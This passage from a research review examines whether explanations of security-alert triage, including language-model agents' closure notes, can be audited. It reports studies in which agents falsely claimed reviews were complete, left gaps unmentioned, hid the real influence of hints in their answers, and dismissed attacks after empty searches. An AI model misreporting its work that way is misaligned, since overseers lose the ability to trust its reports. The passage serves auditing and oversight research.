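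A list of scores loses the order of events and the links between them. Some detectors instead use a provenance graph, in which the points are processes, files and network addresses, and each connection is an event, such as a process reading a file. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds explanations to one such detector, KAIROS. KAIROS learns normal activity by predicting each event's type, and treats a badly predicted event as suspicious. It raises an alert if enough suspicious events involve the same processes or files over one or more 15-minute windows.

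PROVEX takes up to 25 of the most surprising events in each window and uses three methods to find the connections that explain them. GraphMask and GNNExplainer both search for a small set of connections that preserves the model's output. The third method learns a range of plausible sets, because Dhanuka and Rastogi found that a small change in the starting conditions could make the standard methods select different connections. Two parts of a graph can explain the same anomaly equally well, and a method that returns only one leaves out an equally good explanation.

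The test case was a recorded attack from a 2018 exercise by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In that attack a web server started a command shell, which wrote a file and sent data to an outside address. Dhanuka and Rastogi removed individual connections and ran the detector again:

| Connection removed | Importance | Change in anomaly score | Alert still raised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts the shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
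| Shell writes a library file | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| Shell contacts the outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Remote-login service writes to a log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
| Task scheduler writes a temporary file | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

This is good evidence that the explanation was faithful, though it comes from a single attack. An analyst can also check the explanation, because each connection corresponds to a record in the system's log, whereas a SHAP score such as "low traffic, −0.4" does not.

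PROVEX starts only after KAIROS has raised an alert, and its method would be hard to apply to suppressed activity. It looks for connections that raised the score, and there may be none if KAIROS found nothing surprising. A version for benign verdicts would have to search for connections that lowered the score, such as a history of the same server starting shells for routine maintenance. It could remove that history and check whether an alert appeared. Dhanuka and Rastogi did not try this, and they did not test the explanations with analysts in a formal study.

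PROVEX also explained false positives. In one window, the detector flagged harmless but rare maintenance, and the explanation faithfully showed the unusual events behind the score. Dhanuka and Rastogi warn that such an explanation might make the error seem justified, though it might also help an analyst to see it. If a system hid a real attack for a plausible reason, a faithful explanation could mislead an analyst in the same way.

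### Which verdicts get an explanation?

Tolay measured the effect of explaining only the attacks that a model reports. On a test set that was half attacks, this policy halved the number of explanations but covered none of the missed attacks, because the model had labelled them benign. The models classified traffic from internet-connected devices, not SOC alerts, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

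When Tolay also explained every prediction with a probability between 40% and 60%, the explanations still covered only a small fraction of the missed attacks. Most missed attacks scored below 40%, so a SOC that reviews only borderline closures would overlook them. Covering about 95% of the missed attacks required explaining between 77% and 85% of all predictions, depending on the model.

At that point it is simpler to explain everything, if explanations can be produced quickly enough for the model. SHAP produced about 3,400 explanations a second for XGBoost but only seven a second for a random forest, another kind of tree-based model. ING chose XGBoost, so explaining every benign verdict takes little computing time, although somebody still has to read the explanations.

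### Different methods, different reasons

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same verdict. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared rankings of inputs on four public sets of network traffic, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average across pairs of set-ups was between 0.26 and 0.31. Part of that disagreement is legitimate, because the pairs included different models, which may rely on different inputs. But when the researchers applied SHAP and LIME to the same neural network on one dataset, the correlation was −0.14, so an analyst with both explanations would have had two almost unrelated lists.

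SHAP and LIME scores also differ widely from logic-based explanations. *Extending XReason* (2025) found that formally proved explanations had an average correlation of only 0.14 with SHAP and 0.18 with LIME. The comparison is rough because the formal method only separates inputs that guarantee the verdict from those that don't, so it can't match a full ranking. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports that several inputs appeared in more than 80% of logic-based explanations but had low or zero SHAP scores. The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because the logic-based method identifies the inputs that guarantee a verdict, while SHAP divides a score among all the inputs.

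Rerunning an explanation method only partly checks whether its explanations are right. In six of El-Mahmoud and colleagues' twelve tests of LIME, repeated runs always selected the same top inputs. When the researchers changed how LIME made its altered copies and corrected the copies that broke network rules, the average overlap between runs in those six tests fell from 100% to 57.5%. The perfect agreement had depended on how LIME made the copies, so it was weak evidence that the explanations were right.

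Studies also disagree about which method is best. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that SHAP did better than DeepLIFT on a neural network by their measure of fidelity, whereas DeepLIFT did better in the Tallinn study. The two studies used different data, models and measures, so a SOC would need to repeat the comparison on its own triage model.

Explanations of harmless activity may be steadier than those of attacks, though the evidence is limited. Tolay altered traffic slightly, without changing the verdict, and compared the SHAP scores before and after. For XGBoost, the scores changed by an average of 13% for harmless traffic and 24% for attacks. The most important case here is an attack with a benign verdict, but the sample contained only three per model, too few to draw a conclusion.

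### When two inputs carry the same information

Suppose the triage model in the scanner example also receives the computer's address range, and every authorised scanner sits in a range that belongs to the security team. The listing and the address range then carry the same information, and a model can use either or both. If it uses them equally, each might have a SHAP value of −1.05, instead of −2.1 for the listing. The total is still −2.9, but changing the listing alone now raises it only to −1.85, a probability of 14%. The alert would stay hidden, and an analyst testing one input at a time would conclude that neither decided the verdict.

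Retraining can also shift most of the score from one input to the other. Next month's model might give the address range −2.0 and the listing −0.1. The verdict would be the same, but the analyst would now be looking at a correct address range, with no reason to ask whether the scanner list is out of date.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof that no method can avoid this. When inputs are correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (placing every input in order). If two inputs are interchangeable, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change when the model does. The theorem concerns an input's average importance, but Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single predictions are, on average, at least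 as unstable.

Their survey found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In a medical dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models, close to the 50% expected by chance. These are not security data, but network records also contain strongly correlated features. *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment for Intelligent Governance* (2026) found them among the packet counts and data volumes in CICIDS2017, a common test set for intrusion detection.

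In Tolay's security experiment, an input called Number dominated XGBoost's built-in ranking of importance. When Tolay removed it and retrained the model, a combined measure of precision and recall fell from 0.98560 to 0.98557. Other inputs evidently supplied almost the same information, so the ranking greatly overstated how much the model needed Number.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over many retrained models and reporting a tie where inputs are interchangeable. In simulated data, 25 models were enough to bring changes of order below 1%. For the two tumour measures, 25 models still left a 30% chance of a swap, and 50 removed it. The average is steadier, but it describes many models, and an analyst reviewing a suppressed alert wants to know about the one that suppressed it. Their other suggestion, reporting correlated inputs as a group, suits that purpose better. In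 the example, the listing and the address range together contribute −2.1, and removing both raises the probability to 31%, enough to display the alert.

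## Can a language model's written reasons for closing an alert be checked?

A language-model agent explains its verdict in a written note, which is easier to read than feature scores but harder to test. An auditor reviewing a closed alert needs to know whether the facts in the note appear in the logs, whether they support a benign verdict, and whether the note describes what actually produced that verdict. A note can match the logs without supporting the verdict or describing what produced it.

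### A true note that proves nothing

Suppose an agent closed the Singapore login and left this note:

> Benign. The user entered the correct password at the first attempt. The user's laptop has raised no malware alerts in the past 24 hours. A search for new mail-forwarding rules returned no records.

Every statement is true, but none helps distinguish a traveller from a thief. Someone with a stolen password would also enter it correctly. A thief in Singapore would use their own computer, so the login would not trigger an alert on the employee's laptop. The mail search covered the hour before the login, so it could not show what the account did afterwards.

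The note may also leave out the real reason. Suppose the agent read how analysts handled earlier cases, as Elastic's agent does, and found that they had closed 38 of the last 40 impossible-travel alerts. It then closed the new alert, but its note didn't mention that history. If an engineer removes the history and runs the agent again, and it escalates the alert, then the history decided the original verdict.

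A note can support its verdict and still be unfaithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes "post-rationalized" citations, where a model already has its answer and then finds a document that supports it. If the agent had reached its verdict from the case history and then found a VPN record that explained both logins, an auditor would be right to accept the closure but would not learn that the agent might have closed the alert without it.

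### The cited facts are usually real

Older systems often invented evidence. *eX-NIDS* (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 3 explain network traffic that a detector had flagged as malicious. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 referred to features that were in the input almost every time, but Llama 3 did so only about 80% of the time. In Canale's simulation, the models cited only real events but still closed alerts about attacks. Software can look up each cited record, so a SOC can catch invented citations before a person reads the note.

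*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports a detector that copied all of its cited evidence word for word from the input. When the researchers removed everything except that evidence, the detector's decision stayed the same in 95.64% of cases. This is a good sign that the cited evidence was enough to produce the decision, although the model may have used other evidence too. The detector also had 100% recall on critical cases, so there were no missed attacks among them whose explanations an auditor could examine.

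*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) has the same gap. It scored explanations only for attacks that the models had correctly identified, rating them between 3.79 and 4.64 out of 5 for how well they matched the real attack.

### ALERT-BENCH: what agents looked for before closing

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on closures. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, gives an agent one alert and leaves it to find the rest of the evidence. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity, including an attack, through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The agent could look up related alerts, search for a user or address, count alerts and look for unusual patterns. It then escalated or dismissed the alert and wrote a justification. The researchers scored the decisions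 against hidden labels, so the results bear directly on alerts that a SOC would suppress.

The test had 1,247 alerts, of which 225 concerned the attack. The model was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It investigated every alert with each of five common ways of organising a language model's work, making 6,235 investigations. Some counts in this table come from combining the paper's published rates:

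| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts dismissed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Reads each result before choosing the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
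| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, missed the fewest attacks, but 91 of its 1,112 dismissals were still wrong, a false omission rate of 8.2%. Chain-of-Verification missed the most, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert.

The agents treated empty searches as evidence that nothing had happened. With ReAct, the agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five approaches, 1,148 investigations ended in dismissal without retrieving any records, and 211 of those (18.4%) concerned the attack. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the test, so these alerts were about as likely as any other to concern the attack. A note that "no related activity was found" would have been accurate in all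 1,148 cases but would have given almost no reason to close the alert.

In the other 391 wrong dismissals, the agent had retrieved at least one record. Some of those records may have been irrelevant, but useful evidence was usually available, because 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of the five approaches. The approaches mostly missed different attacks.

The agents also did not look harder before closing an alert, even though a closed alert could go unseen from then on. The average number of searches and other tool calls before a dismissal was between 0.86 and 1.25 times the number before an escalation. In four of the five approaches, fewer calls returned records before a dismissal than before an escalation. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

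Self-review made the decisions worse. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, 79 of them from right to wrong, and in 74 of the 95 cases it had retrieved no new record. Chain-of-Verification changed 157 decisions, and 132 of the new decisions were wrong. Its review reduced the number of attack alerts it escalated from 121 to 67. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a line such as "verdict confirmed on review" if the same model was only rereading its own work.

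### An agent that must justify closing

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, which divides the investigation among four components. The Strategist decides what to search for and proposes a verdict. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, found nothing or failed. The Adversary challenges the proposed verdict using the evidence, without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning. The Judge then decides the verdict or requests another round of searching. It may close an alert only if the evidence positively indicates harmless activity or the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing it. AIDA records all of this in a ledger that the components can add to but not overwrite.

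With the same model and search tools, AIDA dismissed only seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless alerts. It averaged 4.79 tool calls before a dismissal and 2.27 before an escalation. An investigation took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents. Analysts would have received 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% under the other approaches.

This is a large improvement, but the Adversary and Judge did not cause the fall in missed attacks. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time on a harmless alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation. In all seven wrong dismissals, the Adversary rated its own challenge at 0.2 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Judge upheld the dismissal. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, the same number as the full system. So a second reader with access to the evidence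 never corrected a wrong dismissal, though there were only seven to correct, and three of those alerts exactly matched harmless log lines.

Better instructions probably explain part of the gain. The Strategist's prompt states that a scanning alert may contain the only sign of an attack, and that a lack of related events does not make it harmless. This advice is sensible, but it suits the test unusually well, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts concerned someone scanning a website for hidden pages or weaknesses. Two detection rules raised all 220 and no harmless alerts, so a filter that escalated everything from those two rules and closed the rest would have beaten AIDA. A SOC could not have known this in advance, but it means the headline result shows little about quieter attacks.

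AIDA also did well on a second recording with a wider range of attacks, catching 19 of the 20 attack alerts in a set of 337 alerts. It missed one despite running a search. The attacker was trying a long list of page addresses, but the Strategist searched for the single address named in the alert. That address appeared only once, so the search returned only the original alert. The Strategist, Adversary and Judge all agreed to dismiss it. A search for the attacker's network address would presumably have found the rest of the scan.

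GPT-4.1 is now several generations old. Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA with five open-weight models on the 300-alert set. Their scores on a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.95 for Qwen3.5 9B, the same score as GPT-4.1. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with a stronger closed model, so the 40% to 70% miss rates do not show how current products would perform.

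Stronger models classify alerts well when someone else has chosen the evidence. On one set of 100 alerts, Jajodia and colleagues found that GPT-5 classified 98 correctly, including 48 of the 50 real ones. On a second set, it caught four of five attacks. But their benchmark supplies the relevant recording of network traffic, so it doesn't test whether the agent can find the evidence itself. When Gemini 4 had to run its own searches in Canale's simulation, it still closed many attack alerts.

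### Do models report their real reasons?

Research on whether models' stated reasons are faithful mostly uses general tasks, such as quiz questions and maths problems, rather than alerts. Some of it is still relevant to auditors, who usually see only the final note and not the longer reasoning that many models write before answering.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in another 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time.

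One kind of hint pointed to a previous answer, like the case history in the Singapore example. When models followed that hint, they acknowledged it only in their reasoning 72.2% of the time. Overall rates of reasoning-only acknowledgement ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. Young detected acknowledgements by searching for keywords, which can miss paraphrases.

Attaching the full reasoning to the closure note would help, but it wouldn't show which step mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's effect by restarting a model many times from each point in its reasoning and counting how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. One remark had no effect, while the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that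 tried to pick out the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what was possible. The tests used small models on maths problems. Larger models may not be easier to audit. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Links to evidence can mislead as well. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a small model to answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then ran the model again. On two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model switched its citation to the altered passage about 14% of the time, even though the original source was still there. On a third set the figure was 9%, and on web pages it was 3%.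 Further training that rewarded correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. The equivalent in a SOC would be a link to a log entry that shares a user name or address with the claim but had no part in the verdict.

The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a patient who differs in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removes:

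gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. However, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong.

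These tasks resemble alert triage more than quiz questions do, because each case paired a short list of attributes with a yes-or-no decision. If the result carries over to triage, a closure note could help an auditor guess which similar alerts the agent would also close, but it would not show whether any of those closures was right.

These percentages don't estimate how many closure notes are unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of their own behaviour, partly because the same model can give different output from one run to the next.

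### Can links and a list of gaps replace faithfulness?

One reply, in line with Fok and Weld's argument, is that an auditor doesn't need the model's real reason for closing the alert if the note links every claim to a log record and lists what the agent did not check.

The reply works well for the Singapore note. An auditor who followed the link to the mail search would see that it covered the wrong hour. A list of gaps would include the account's activity after 9:40 and the device used to log in, which are the obvious things to check next. The auditor could then reopen the alert without needing to know that the verdict had come from the case history.

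A language model may not accurately report which evidence it read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, sets of files to review and asked them to report how they had scoped the work. The files were short enough for each model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The share of incomplete reviews with either problem ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one of the GPT-5.6 models.

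Agents that falsely claimed their reviews were complete also missed more of the defects the researchers had planted, 58.2% compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The tasks were document and code reviews, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem. It might be less common for alerts with only a handful of relevant logs. Still, an auditor shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of what it left out.

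Agents also leave most of their actions out of their reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs for 5,115 sessions of agents working with software developers. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned only 9.4% of the actions. Any summary has to omit some actions, but the list of gaps needs to include what the agent did not do, and only 5.3% of the claims were about that.

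Software should therefore write the list from the record of searches, as AIDA's Executor could. It can report that the mail search covered 8:40 to 9:40, that the device log did not respond and that no search covered later activity. To report a search that never ran, the software needs a checklist for that kind of alert, and the list would leave out any skipped search that isn't on the checklist. The list also wouldn't expose a badly chosen query. In AIDA's miss on the second recording, the software would have marked the search for related web requests as done.

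A SOC can also design its system so that part of the explanation is faithful. In *MARS* (2026), a system for analysing malware, the language model makes claims, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed rule outside the model turns them into a score. Anyone with the saved claims can repeat the calculation and see how the claims produced the score. But the claims may be false, and the record doesn't explain why the model made them.

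An auditor who reopened the Singapore alert because of the bad mail search would have fixed one mistake, but the agent would have gone on closing other impossible-travel alerts because of the case history, each with a different plausible note. To find that cause, an engineer can remove the history and rerun the agent on a batch of closed alerts. Each alert needs several runs with the history and several without, because Canale found that Gemini 4's output can vary even at the setting meant to prevent this. If the verdicts change consistently when the history is removed, the history influenced them, whatever reasons the notes gave. The engineer still has to suspect the history before testing it, and notes that don't mention it won't help with that.

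## What do analysts ask of explanations, and how well can they justify their own decisions?

Three research teams have asked security practitioners what they want from explanations, and a fourth tested whether analysts could explain their own verdicts. Practitioners mostly asked for local context and a next step. In the test, analysts usually judged alerts correctly but usually couldn't give a valid reason. All this evidence comes from alerts that people could see, so it is only indirect evidence about suppressed ones.

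### Context and next steps

Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 people between November 2021 and September 2022, before language models were used for triage, so their results are best read as a baseline. Only two of the participants were security analysts. Seven were managers, and the rest were engineers, developers, researchers and a penetration tester. The participants considered four kinds of explanation: the features that mattered most, a confidence score, similar past examples, and the history of the file or address involved. Each kind seemed helpful to between 14 and 16 participants, but two thought none of them was enough.

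Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the event. Nobody thought a confidence score would help them understand the event. One manager compared a machine-learning alert to a car's check-engine light, which indicates a fault without identifying it. The manager wanted to know which addresses and ports to block.

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, collected 248 survey responses from SOC staff and interviewed 24 analysts (nine in tier 1, eleven in tier 2 and four in tier 3). They report no percentages from the survey, so their findings rest mainly on the interviews. During triage, analysts wanted a short summary, a telling sign such as a known malicious domain, and a recommended action. They rarely mentioned using graphs of feature scores. They also wanted to know how an alert related to other alerts,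 and one complained that a popular detection product had no information about the organisation it protected.

A study from Norway found more interest in the model itself. For *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people from one SOC in 2022. Participants first saw an alert from a written signature, which fires when one address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. They then saw a similar alert from a neural network, both without an explanation and with the three features that SHAP or LIME scored highest. They didn't expect either kind of alert to be quicker to analyse, but thought the neural network's alert required more skill.

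The researchers had planned to hide the model's details, but many participants wanted to know more about it than SHAP and LIME showed. They also asked for context, including where the sensor was in the network, which machines belonged to the organisation, and how often the signature or model had been right before.

These wishes are compatible because they serve different decisions. Context helps an analyst judge one alert, while a track record helps them decide how much to rely on the detector. But to know how often the system hides attacks, they would need the false omission rate, which is the share of hidden alerts that were real attacks. A record of how often raised alerts were real doesn't measure this.

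Analysts' wish for next steps is also harder to meet when the verdict is benign. The next step after a malicious verdict might be to block an address, but after a benign one it is usually to do nothing, which gives a reviewer nothing to check. A more useful suggestion for the Singapore login would be to check the device log to see which laptop the person used. None of the three teams tested such suggestions, because their examples explained alerts that a detector had raised.

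*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) comes closer to describing what a closure note needs. Okada, Oba and Yanai interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations about what makes a good written report on an alert. The resulting criteria include stating assumptions and constraints, and using local context such as the role of the affected machine. Both matter as much in a report that closes an alert as in one that escalates it.

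### Rules that somebody else wrote

Written rules seem easier to understand than a trained model because anyone can read the condition that matched, and seven of the practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues found rule-based tools usable. Two, however, said that rules become hard to interpret when they are complex or when the reader didn't write them. One manager said that staff puzzled by an alert would ask "Who wrote the signature?" and look for that person. Another participant checked rules and models in much the same way, by running them on old data and looking for false positives.

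Those comments were about detection rules, but a tuning exception has the same weakness. An analyst may see exactly which addresses an exception covers and still not know why an engineer added them, or whether the reason still holds. Analysts are also less likely to ask about an exception than about a rule, because they don't see the alerts it hides.

An explanation of a visible alert can sometimes expose a hidden one. One engineer told Mink and colleagues that if a tool flagged some traffic and showed that it had let similar traffic through earlier, the engineer would investigate the earlier traffic too. But another engineer worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst that a real attack is a false positive.

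### Would analysts give up accuracy for a better explanation?

Rastogi and colleagues report that participants would accept a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The published interviews contain little evidence for this. One analyst said that extra information that was 60% accurate would still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when it was wrong. This reasoning doesn't account for what happens the other 40% of the time. It also assumes that analysts discover the errors, which they often won't if the error closed an alert.

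Whether it makes sense to give up some accuracy for alerts that are easier to understand depends on the kind of error. Eriksson and Grov argue that a model with more false alerts may sometimes be preferable if its alerts are easier to understand. False alerts create extra work, which analysts notice and can weigh against the benefit.

When a system closes alerts, good explanations can make up for lower accuracy only if analysts review enough of the closures. Suppose that 100 real attacks raise alerts. One system gives no explanations and wrongly closes five of the alerts, while another gives excellent explanations and wrongly closes 15. The second system's explanations would have to lead analysts to reopen at least ten of the 15 for it to miss no more attacks than the first. If analysts review a random tenth of all closures, they will typically see only one or two of the 15.

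Rastogi and colleagues also propose that trust rises with the amount of detail in an explanation, then falls when there is too much. They based this on trust scores they assigned to what interviewees said. The paper includes twenty of those scores, which average 4.8 out of 10 for low complexity, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high, so they show no fall. The unpublished scores may show one, and several interviewees said that long explanations slowed them down. Even better trust scores would show only how much analysts trusted the system, not whether that trust was justified.

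### Why a preference is weak evidence

Interviews and surveys are a good way to learn which explanations analysts would be willing to read, but they provide poor evidence of which ones improve decisions. A persuasive explanation can make a wrong verdict seem right, and analysts can't report attacks they unknowingly dismissed. To show a benefit, researchers have to compare the decisions analysts make with and without explanations.

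A newer SANS Institute survey of 536 security and IT practitioners, reported in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), has the same limit. Two-thirds said that AI guidance had misled them at least once in the past year, and 9% said more than 20 times, but these figures cover only the occasions they noticed. According to a SANS instructor, practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an alert is real. They may have more reason to be cautious about letting it dismiss alerts, because a false dismissal usually ends an investigation, while a false confirmation starts one that people can see.

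Analysts' behaviour can differ from what they report. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent called the Companion, which two of the researchers built while working as analysts in a university SOC. It gathers evidence about an alert and drafts the closing report. Six other analysts used it on 108 real tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

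One frequent user of the Companion said that it saved ten minutes per ticket, but the measurements don't show this saving. The analyst's tickets took a median of 20.6 minutes with the Companion. Before using it, the analyst had estimated eight minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The saving could still be real, because the measured time includes interruptions and the analyst may have chosen harder tickets. Two other frequent users closed tickets faster than most of their own estimates for manual work.

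A change in the Companion's output gave the clearest sign of what these analysts valued. At first it reported the results of its lookups as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in about four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the web pages behind the lookups. Over the next two months, analysts used the Companion on another 105 tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots in the closing reports for 95 of them. There was no control group, but the analysts had asked for this kind of evidence.

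A screenshot lets an analyst confirm that a result is genuine without repeating the lookup, but it doesn't show that the Companion looked in the right place.

### Six alerts from the analysts' own SOC

In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues tested how well 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe could justify their decisions. They had found only one earlier study that required SOC practitioners to give reasons for their triage decisions, and it had four participants.

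The researchers chose six cases from the SOC's own systems, with 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events, all from weeks earlier. They checked the correct answers against incident records and the asset database, which lists the organisation's machines and their roles. The analysts had 30 minutes, about five per case, and could use their normal tools but not AI. For each case they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

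Three researchers judged the reasons. A reason generally passed if it showed that the analyst understood why the verdict was correct, or if it would be useful to another analyst. "This is suspicious" would fail, as would copying the SIEM's message. A reason given for a wrong verdict failed automatically.

| Case | Answer | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Valid reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan by an internal server | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
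| Developers' outgoing connections | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's control server | True alarm | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi traffic flagged as malicious | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined PowerShell script | True alarm | 10 | 4 |

Analysts made the correct decision in 60 of 72 cases (83%), but gave a valid reason in only 22 of those 60. They gave a wrong or vague reason in 35 and no reason in three. The abstract puts the share of valid reasons at 39%, which matches 22 of the 57 reasons that analysts wrote for correct decisions. The share is 37% of all 60 correct decisions and 31% of all 72 decisions. The last column of the table adds up to 23, one more than the published total, a difference too small to matter.

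The 83% score is less impressive than it sounds, because an analyst who called every alarm false would have scored 67%. On the two true alarms, the analysts got 19 of 24 decisions right, wrongly called the alarm false in four, and left one blank. Security tools had already blocked both threats, but in those four decisions the analysts made the same mistake as a machine that judges a real threat benign.

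Experience and confidence didn't predict who gave good reasons for their decisions. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons, while another who rated their own SOC skills as low gave several good ones. The three best performers compared several log fields and checked them against the asset database. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or that database, and they evidently had trouble finding it in five minutes.

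### Eleven right answers and one reason

The gap between correct verdicts and accepted reasons was largest for an alarm about developers' network traffic. Computers in the developers' part of the network had made outgoing connections, which set off four alerts over 48 hours. The alarm was false because a firewall rule explicitly allowed developers to make these connections. Eleven of the twelve analysts called it a false alarm, and the other didn't answer. Two of the eleven gave no reason, and eight gave one that the researchers rejected.

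The only accepted reason for closing the alert was "developer test". Another analyst wrote "download Ubuntu", referring to an operating system. That may have described the traffic accurately, but it didn't justify closing the alert, because this SOC investigates software downloads. Some participants said the activity had simply felt normal.

The difference would matter if an engineer used these answers to write a tuning exception. "Developer traffic is normal" would justify hiding every alert from that part of the network, including one about an intruder on a developer's computer. If the answer were "The developer firewall rule allows this connection", the engineer could justify hiding only what the rule covers, and a later reviewer would know which rule to read.

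The exercise may understate what the analysts knew. Moosmann and colleagues accept that some may have known the right reason but expressed it badly. Most said they hadn't had enough time. They also had to work alone, although 92% said they normally consult colleagues when unsure. A correct judgement based on experience is valuable even if the analyst can't put it into words, but someone reading the record later can't tell it from a lucky guess.

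The scoring was also uncertain. One of the three judges considered "developer test" too vague, which would mean that nobody explained the case. The answer to the Windows case is uncertain too. The table of cases lists it as a trivial false alarm, but a footnote says the machine should never have produced this traffic and classifies it as a true alarm. If the footnote is right, the number of correct verdicts falls from 60 to 54.

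These results come from 12 people in one SOC and six hand-picked cases, and Moosmann and colleagues don't claim that they apply elsewhere. The choice of cases clearly affects the results. The vulnerability scan, which had an obvious identifying sign, produced about a third of the valid reasons. In the other cases, only 15 of 48 correct verdicts came with a valid reason. Two of the judges had also helped to choose the cases. The exercise is good evidence that analysts can be right without giving a usable reason, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in other SOCs.

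### Past closures as a standard for machines

AACT and Elastic's agent both treat analysts' past decisions as a standard, and the Tallinn study scored explanations partly against the inputs analysts chose. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey, describes how alerts that analysts confirm as false positives can also feed into suppression rules. It concludes that the field still lacks an auditable way to do this without creating blind spots that attackers could control.

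If the answers in the exercise resemble ordinary closure notes, analysts' past verdicts are a better guide than the reasons they recorded. If a triage model closed the developers' alert and correctly cited the firewall rule, its explanation would match only one of the eleven correct answers. A vague note saying that the traffic looked normal might match more. A SOC that scored explanations by their similarity to analysts' notes could therefore reward the worse explanation.

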